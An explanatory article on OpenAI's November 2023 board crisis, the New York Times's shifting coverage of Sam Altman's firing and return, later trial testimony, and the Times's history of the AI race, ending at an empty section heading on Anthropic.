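# The New York Times and OpenAI in late 2023: the board crisis, the history of the A.I. race and the copyright suit

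## OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the night of 21 November it had agreed to take him back. The New York Times covered the affair closely. On 3 December the paper published a long history of the people behind the A.I. race, and on 27 December it sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, for copyright infringement, while continuing to report on OpenAI.

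### A company under a nonprofit

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means a machine that can do the intellectual work a human can, but OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not claim in 2023 to have built AGI.

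OpenAI had built a series of large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model takes in a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true next word. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. To write, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a model of this kind that was trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

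Training such models takes a great deal of computing power, and by 2018 OpenAI's leaders had realized that donations would not pay for it, according to Allyn (2023), in *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. In 2019 they set up a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit so that they could take investors' money. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, explains that all investors agreed to a ceiling on returns and to control by the nonprofit's board, which was to run the business for the nonprofit's charitable purposes. The ceiling was 100 times the investment, according to the article *Non-profit motives*, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. A later rule change was to raise the ceiling by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

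The for-profit's operating agreement also required its duty to the mission and the charter to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later plans to restructure, quoted the passage.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. By November 2023 its total was usually given as $13 billion, which was the amount committed, not the amount already paid. Some reports at the time did not distinguish between the two, while TIME put the amount invested at more than $11 billion. The investment did not give Microsoft a board seat. According to *Non-profit motives*, its licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and the board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and therefore when Microsoft's rights to new technology ended.

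The directors could also dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. The charter describes their position: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. In an ordinary company the directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He told the jury that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important tasks, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's own documents from 2023 are consistent with his testimony on this general point.

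In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27 percent.

### The six directors

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three of them, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during the year, and the others had not agreed on replacements by November. Three of the remaining six were founders of OpenAI who worked there.

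Sam Altman, 38, had been chief executive since 2019. Before that he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups. Greg Brockman was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped pioneer modern AI.

The other three were independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no shares in it. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was also an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation, a policy research institute, and had sat on the board since November 2018. Helen Toner was a director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies how new technologies affect national security.

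Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It overlaps with the Rationalists, a community that grew up around blogs and online forums, especially LessWrong, and began with an interest in reasoning better. Many people in both communities think advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some began working to prevent this years before ChatGPT existed. The Times's fullest account of the crisis, by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise, appeared on 9 December 2023 and also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It describes effective altruists as a community that believes AI could one day destroy humanity. This description is incomplete, because many effective altruists spend their time on global poverty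 or the treatment of farm animals, and not all of them believe AI could destroy humanity.

With six directors, removing Altman took four votes. The three independents could not do it alone, and they needed one of the founders.

### 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted one by one to dismiss Altman on a video call that lasted about 15 minutes. Neither Altman nor Brockman knew of it. The Times based this account on interviews, and a document from the 2026 trial supports the date. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that all four signed a paper that day that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

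At about noon on Friday 17 November, Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined a video call that he expected to be with Sutskever alone. The three independent directors were also on the call, and Sutskever read a statement firing him. OpenAI (2023) then posted a notice on its website giving one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The notice gave no example, and the fuller explanations given later differ.

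Under the same notice, Brockman lost his position as chairman but stayed on as president. The notice listed only four remaining directors, so he had also lost his board seat. He resigned within hours. Microsoft reportedly learned of the firing one minute before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, issued a short message supporting "Mira and the team". That afternoon the directors spoke by video to about 15 OpenAI executives, who said they would leave unless the directors resigned by the evening.

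Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman, who was back in San Francisco, and asked him to help steady the company. More than two dozen of his supporters gathered at his house. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief. The directors began to discuss terms for Altman's return, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, helped the two sides negotiate. The directors also looked for another interim chief in case the talks failed. Nadella suggested to Altman that he might come to Microsoft.

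**Sunday 19 November.** Altman and his allies gave the board until 10 a.m. to resign. The deadline passed, and talks went on all day, with Altman at OpenAI's offices and the independent directors joining online from home. The two sides could not agree on who should join the board, whether Altman should get his seat back, or whether a law firm should review his conduct. In the evening the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

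Nadella responded the same day. In a post included in Nadella (2023), *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, he announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. An archived copy of the post is timestamped 7:53 a.m. universal time on Monday, 20 November, which was 11:53 p.m. on Sunday in California. The trial evidence includes a text exchange in which Murati tells Altman that the board wants a new chief "in place tonight". Field places the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but by that hour in California, Nadella had already publicly welcomed Shear. The time in the exhibit is probably also universal time, which would put the texts at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in California.

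On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter saying they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* (2023), they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and appointed two new independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, which meant calling for his own resignation from the board, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

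Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from roughly 770 employees. Allyn reported 702. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times, counted 747 of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of Monday. The New York Times's figure of "more than 700" is safe to use for that day. The three independent directors still did not resign, and Nadella said in interviews that he would back Altman at either company.

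On Tuesday 21 November, D'Angelo and Altman spoke directly, and the two sides agreed on a board of three: Taylor as chairman, the former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. The Times gave two accounts of how Summers came to be proposed. *Five days of chaos*, written the day after the deal, reported that Altman's allies put forward all three names and that nobody involved had explained where the idea of Summers came from. In the December account, D'Angelo suggested Summers and Altman liked the idea. The later account is based on more interviews, but its reporters do not say who told them this.

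Under the deal, Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without board seats. Altman also accepted an independent investigation of his leadership and dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

**Wednesday 22 November.** Some chronologies date Altman's return to the 22nd because OpenAI announced the deal late on Tuesday evening in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday in New York. Shear had held the post for about two days.

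The formal steps took another week. On 29 November OpenAI confirmed the new board and Altman's reinstatement, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Murati returned to her old job. Microsoft was to have a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff that day, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee, and Taylor promised a committee of directors to oversee the investigation. On 8 December Taylor announced that the committee had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation.

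### The Times's reporters

Metz, Mickle, Isaac, Weise and Nico Grant covered the story for the Times. The December account of the crisis, written by four reporters, draws on interviews with more than 25 people with knowledge of the events, many of whom it does not name. During those weeks the Times was negotiating with OpenAI over the use of Times articles.

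## How the Times explained the firing, and what later testimony showed

The board's notice gave no example of Altman's lack of candor, so reporters had to piece together the reasons from mostly anonymous sources. Over three weeks, the Times's explanation changed from fear of dangerous AI to a dispute about Altman's honesty and the board's power to control him. Sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 supports most of the later explanation and corrects parts of it.

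### Four articles in five days

On 18 November, the day after the firing, the Times published Cade Metz's *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster*, which also ran in the Deccan Herald. In it, three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he had come to fear that OpenAI was building something dangerous and that Altman took the risk too lightly. Two of them said Sutskever also objected to what he saw as his shrinking role. OpenAI had recently promoted Jakub Pachocki, who helped oversee GPT-4, from a post below Sutskever's to one alongside it. Metz also wrote that McCauley and Toner had ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and that Sutskever was "increasingly aligned with those beliefs".

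Later in the article, Metz quoted a message that is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI had told employees on Saturday morning that the board's decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to how the company handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. The Washington Post published nearly the same words and identified the writer as Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who called the affair "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap's memo does not settle the matter, because he was not a director and wrote that the firing had completely surprised the senior executives, who were still trying to understand it.

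The Times also ran an explainer, *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), which it published online on 19 November and then changed 17 times. A version from after Altman's return contrasted "so-called doomers, who say the technology is moving too quickly" with people who argue that AI can bring lifesaving improvements. "Doomer" is a usually mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The explainer included the board's statement about candor but put Sutskever's alarm about the technology first.

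The reporting had changed direction by 21 November, when Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year and that Sutskever thought Altman was not always honest with the directors. They also reported that the directors had vetted four candidates for one of the empty seats but could not agree, according to two people familiar with the deliberations, and that the deadlock had hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this was the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation".

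The best documented part of the article concerned a paper, because the Times's reporters had seen an email Altman wrote about it and did not have to rely on anyone's memory. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors at Georgetown had published *Decoding Intentions*, about how the public can judge what the countries and companies developing AI intend. Its subtitle mentions "costly signals", which are actions that would hurt anyone who did not mean them. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that it said ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman told colleagues in the email that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company's use of data. Even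 mild criticism "carries a lot of weight" when it comes from a director, he wrote.

According to one person involved, senior leaders including Sutskever then discussed whether to remove Toner. Metz and colleagues wrote that Sutskever "did the unexpected" shortly afterwards and sided with the directors who wanted Altman out.

*Five Days of Chaos*, which appeared on 22 November and also ran in the Oman Observer as *How Altman returned to OpenAI* (2023), is mostly about the negotiations, but it added two details about the causes of the firing. The board had thought for some time that it needed to get Altman "under control", and it was concerned that he was raising money for personal interests, such as a drug development startup, while also raising money for OpenAI. The article nevertheless repeated, almost word for word, the previous day's sentence about whether businesspeople who want to make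 money can work with researchers who worry about AI. The grievances it had just reported do not divide people that way, because a director can object to not being informed whatever he or she thinks about AI.

### Three accounts in December

The Times's article of 9 December, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, reported that Altman had met investors in the Middle East in September about a project to make AI chips. Three people said the board worried that he was not sharing all his plans. On the call with executives the day they fired him, the directors said that Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons.

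The most serious allegation came out of the quarrel over Toner's paper. Altman called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. When directors asked McCauley about this, she said it was "absolutely false". Some of them concluded that Altman was trying to set them against each other. Toner's seat mattered because an ally of Altman in it would have left his opponents one vote short of the four they needed. The Times printed OpenAI's response that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

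A day earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) had reported that Altman offered, during the talks about his return, to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, which is hard to reconcile with that answer. The offer suggests that he knew there was something to apologize for, though he made it in a negotiation and it was not a confession. According to The Decoder, Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and saw the discussions as normal boardroom debate. The Mendocino Voice's account of McCauley's testimony in 2026 does not mention the calls. Exactly what Altman said on them is still in dispute.

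Also on 8 December, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that fall. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*, two people familiar with the board's thinking said the leaders had accused him of psychological abuse and of pitting employees against each other. The Times had only a sentence on employees' complaints. Tiku also questioned the early explanation more openly than the Times did. According to an extract by the bot autotldr, she wrote that the firing was "initially cast as a clash over the safe development of artificial intelligence" but came at least partly from a sense that the board could not oversee Altman. Her sources seem to have been close to the directors, who had every reason to present it that way, but later testimony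 supported their account.

### Sutskever's memo

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the company's charitable purpose. On 1 October 2025, lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition.

Sutskever said he wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors after one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought at the time that the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

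Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his turn against Altman cannot have been as sudden as the Times article of 21 November made it sound. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened as directors left during 2023. The Times was right that the empty seats mattered, but it presented them mainly as something the directors quarrelled over, when they also made the vote possible.

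The same article was right about Toner. Sutskever testified that he had thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, had discussed her removal with Altman, and had at least once supported it, though he evidently wanted Altman gone as well.

Another of the Times's claims remains unresolved. In the December article, two people said that Sutskever had told several directors he might quit after Pachocki's promotion, and that the directors took this as an ultimatum. His lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. Nobody asked him about it in the parts of the deposition that cover the memo and how long he had considered removing Altman. The promotion did bother him, as a section of the memo shows, where he accuses Altman of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he had already been considering Altman's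 removal for a year when Pachocki was promoted in October 2023, so the promotion cannot have given him the idea.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati. In the Times's December article, she is the executive who could not answer when Nadella asked for the board's reasons. Toner later testified, as Field reported, that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Toner also complained that after the firing Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati's role is the largest omission from the December account, at least as reprinted.

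OpenAI's lawyer challenged the memo for relying on Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to most of the other people he named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. The memo is therefore good evidence of what the directors had read when they voted, but much weaker evidence that each episode in it happened.

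The deposition also describes merger talks between the remaining directors and Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the firing, which the reprinted December article does not mention. The merger would have had Anthropic take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the brother and sister who run Anthropic, in which the company expressed "excitement", as The Information reported when the deposition became public. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever confirmed the talks in court in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

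### The trial of May 2026

In a May 2024 interview, which Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the firing, Toner had already accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Two years later she testified to the jury by video. She said the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", "so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One of her examples was the release of ChatGPT, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about this. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children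 with him, so she is not an independent witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

McCauley said in video testimony that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported. She said Altman's behavior had led to repeated crises.

Murati's testimony is harder to place on one side. She complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Standard reported that when a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always". Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She told the court that they had not followed a process anyone could trust.

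None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman came back, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and Musk was seeking $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Sutskever's criticism carries some extra weight because he could lose money by helping Musk's case.

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman lied to them or misled them, and Altman said he did not agree. According to The Mendocino Voice, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Lightcap had given the staff a very similar explanation in 2023. Altman also denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE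 (2026) reported. Other witnesses backed him, including Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, who said that in all his direct experience Altman had been honest with him, and Bret Taylor, who said Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attack on Altman "character assassination".

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had sued after a three-year limit had passed, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court never ruled on the merits, so the verdict did not decide why the board fired Altman or whether he had lied to it.

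### Safety against money

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the affair closely since 2023, rejects the Times's original explanation. In *OpenAI #12*, he called the story that the firing was about AI safety or effective altruism "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies" and by people hostile to anyone who fears that AI might get out of control. He allowed only that such concerns may have led Altman to try to remove directors.

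The evidence mostly supports Mowshowitz's account of the causes. Sutskever's memo began with complaints about lying and the treatment of executives, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Worry about AI was also not limited to the directors who voted against Altman, since he had signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI. The evidence is weaker for Mowshowitz's claim about who spread the story. Metz attributed it to people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, and Lightcap told OpenAI's staff the opposite the day after the firing.

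Still, there is a respectable case that safety had a good deal to do with the firing, and the best evidence is a statement about a safety review. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board, separate from the board of directors, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through this review, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). McCauley described the same incident and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to the Business Insider report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Sutskever's memo also describes the incident, but he had heard about it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. McCauley had received the memo, so all three accounts may come from Murati.

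Other evidence concerns what the directors thought was at stake. According to Field, Murati texted Altman on the weekend after the firing that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". When executives told the board that it was endangering the company, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The Times reported this remark in November 2023, and Sutskever confirmed it in his deposition, adding that Toner had put it even more directly. Sutskever said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters.

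Honesty mattered so much to the directors because of safety. They were supposed to be able to stop a company that might build something dangerous, and they could not do that if its chief executive misled them. Their dispute with Altman was therefore different from a fight between people who wanted to slow down and people who wanted to make money. Toner and McCauley complained of dishonesty and resistance to oversight, not of profits. In a 2022 note to Altman, Murati did object to a $100 million revenue target that she thought OpenAI was chasing by any means, but this was one item in a long list about his management.

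Money explains Altman's return better than his firing, since Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and backed him. Yet Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also signed the letter demanding his reinstatement. She told the jury she had feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

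## "Ego, Fear and Money", the Times's history of the A.I. race

On 3 December 2023, twelve days after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, the Times published *Ego, Fear and Money: How the A.I. Fuse Was Lit*, by Cade Metz, Karen Weise, Nico Grant and Mike Isaac. ABS News Service (2023) also carried it. The reporters had spoken to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, and they presented the fight in OpenAI's boardroom as the latest of many among the people building AI. They argued that those most afraid of the technology decided to build it themselves because they thought nobody else could do it safely, and that distrust among them drove a race. In a Times newsletter that week, Weise and Metz (2023) wrote that each split created more competition, which pushed the companies to move even faster.

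The article opens at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, where he argued by a firepit with his friend Larry Page, then chief executive of Google. Page said humans would eventually merge with machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life-forms, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". The reporters interviewed two people who had been at the party.

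### DeepMind

The article then goes back to 2010, when Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, and two colleagues were looking for money to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and leading Rationalist, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis, who had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, had prepared for the meeting for a year. He talked to Thiel about bishops and knights instead of money, and Thiel invited the group back the next day. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) into the company that became DeepMind.

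The article calls Yudkowsky a leader of people "who called themselves Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", which makes the two sound like one movement that changed its name. But effective altruism had its own founders, including the philosopher William MacAskill.

Musk invested in DeepMind about two years after Thiel. Hassabis had told him over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that colonizing Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed it there. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) puts the investment at $5 million and says Musk made it to keep an eye on the company.

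In the fall of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students, one of them Sutskever, published a paper on a neural network that recognized common objects with surprising accuracy. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns a task by finding patterns in large amounts of data. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million. Hinton turned it down and auctioned the group from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during an AI conference. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft quit, came back at $37 million and quit again. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google.

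DeepMind could not compete at such prices. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, its staff and their salaries were growing fast and Thiel could not or would not provide enough capital. Hassabis and his co-founders would sell only to a buyer that agreed not to put DeepMind's technology to military use and accepted an independent board to oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million. Isaacson adds that Musk tried to raise money to stop the deal and spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet at a party, telling Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI.

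DeepMind's ethics board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room at SpaceX. Musk and Page attended, along with Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, and Reid Hoffman, later an OpenAI director. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, warned in a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming" that the public would blame Google for lost jobs. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The board never met again. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's.

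### How OpenAI began

In the Times's account, Musk built his own lab because he thought Page was dangerously wrong and because he was angry at losing DeepMind. A few weeks after the party, he dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, and that dinner led to OpenAI. Emails released in the Musk lawsuit, compiled online in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, put the beginning earlier.

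On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a plan for a first group of seven to ten people, overseen by Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

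So Musk had already agreed to a rival lab by the time of the party in July. The dinner may have helped to recruit people, but the idea for the lab did not come from it or from the quarrel by the firepit.

Isaacson describes what is plainly the same argument, also at a birthday party in Napa, but dates it to 2013. This would put it before Google bought DeepMind and would help explain why Musk fought the sale. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the filing that opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, also gives 2013. The filing adds little support for that date because it repeats Isaacson's wording, in one place for most of a sentence. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified in April 2026. Two guests and Musk's testimony make 2015 the better supported date, though memories of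 a party that long ago are not very reliable, and the two men often argued about AI.

Musk also told the jury that he "came up with the idea" and said, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). But his own complaint had credited the proposal to Altman, and the emails support this. Page's indifference may well explain why Musk agreed to it.

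The friendship also did not end quite as the Times described. The article says Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party, but it also places them at the same meeting in August. In a September 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that hiring Sutskever away from Google was "what ended the friendship with Larry Page". Fortune (2023) had reported this cause three months before the Times article appeared. Sutskever agreed to join OpenAI on 11 December 2015, the day the organization was announced, so the break probably came about five months after the party and had as much to do with his hiring as with the disagreement over humanity's fate.

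Hassabis also had a grievance. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting and then used them to "double-cross him". The emails make Musk look worse, because they show that he had accepted Altman's plan seven weeks before the meeting.

### Money, control and computing power

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges. Musk had chosen the figure in November 2015, when he told Brockman that they needed a number much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to Roytburg, he eventually gave at least $38 million.

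Musk did fear DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in a February 2016 email, and he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He said its staff were simply scientists trying to figure out intelligence.

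According to four people the Times interviewed, Musk made a plan in late 2017 to take control of OpenAI, turn it into a commercial operation and join it to Tesla. Altman and others resisted. Musk announced his departure to the staff in February 2018, called a researcher who challenged him a "jackass" and walked out. OpenAI then "suddenly needed new financing in a hurry", and Altman ran into Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019.

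The article's outline is right, but the emails change the explanation in two places. The article says that Musk at first wanted a nonprofit, but in November 2015 he told Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit was probably better. By July 2017, Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him that a nonprofit might no longer be right. They fought over control. In a post defending itself against Musk's suit, OpenAI (2024) states that he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI chose which emails to publish there, but Shivon Zilis, a go-between who was no enemy of Musk's, also wrote that he was "fairly non-negotiable" on holding between 50 and 60 percent.

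Sutskever explained the refusal in a letter to Musk that September, which PC Gamer quotes. He wrote that Musk and OpenAI's other founders feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The letter is strong evidence for the Times's thesis about distrust.

The other change concerns money, which OpenAI already needed before Musk left. Sutskever had explained the problem to him eight months earlier, in June 2017. A large cluster of computers used to let a lab run many experiments at once, but it could not make any single large experiment faster, so a university could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to link hundreds of processors together, and a lab could run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

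In July he went further, arguing that the speed of the hardware limited what researchers could discover. Breakthroughs, he said, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait much longer for a result. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips on which neural networks train, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost at up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year, and expected spending to rise exponentially after that. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, but even a fraction of that was more than donors had given.

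Founders who quarrelled less would have faced the same costs, and would probably also have ended up with a company like Microsoft. OpenAI was talking to Microsoft well before Sun Valley. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition.

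### Amodei and Anthropic

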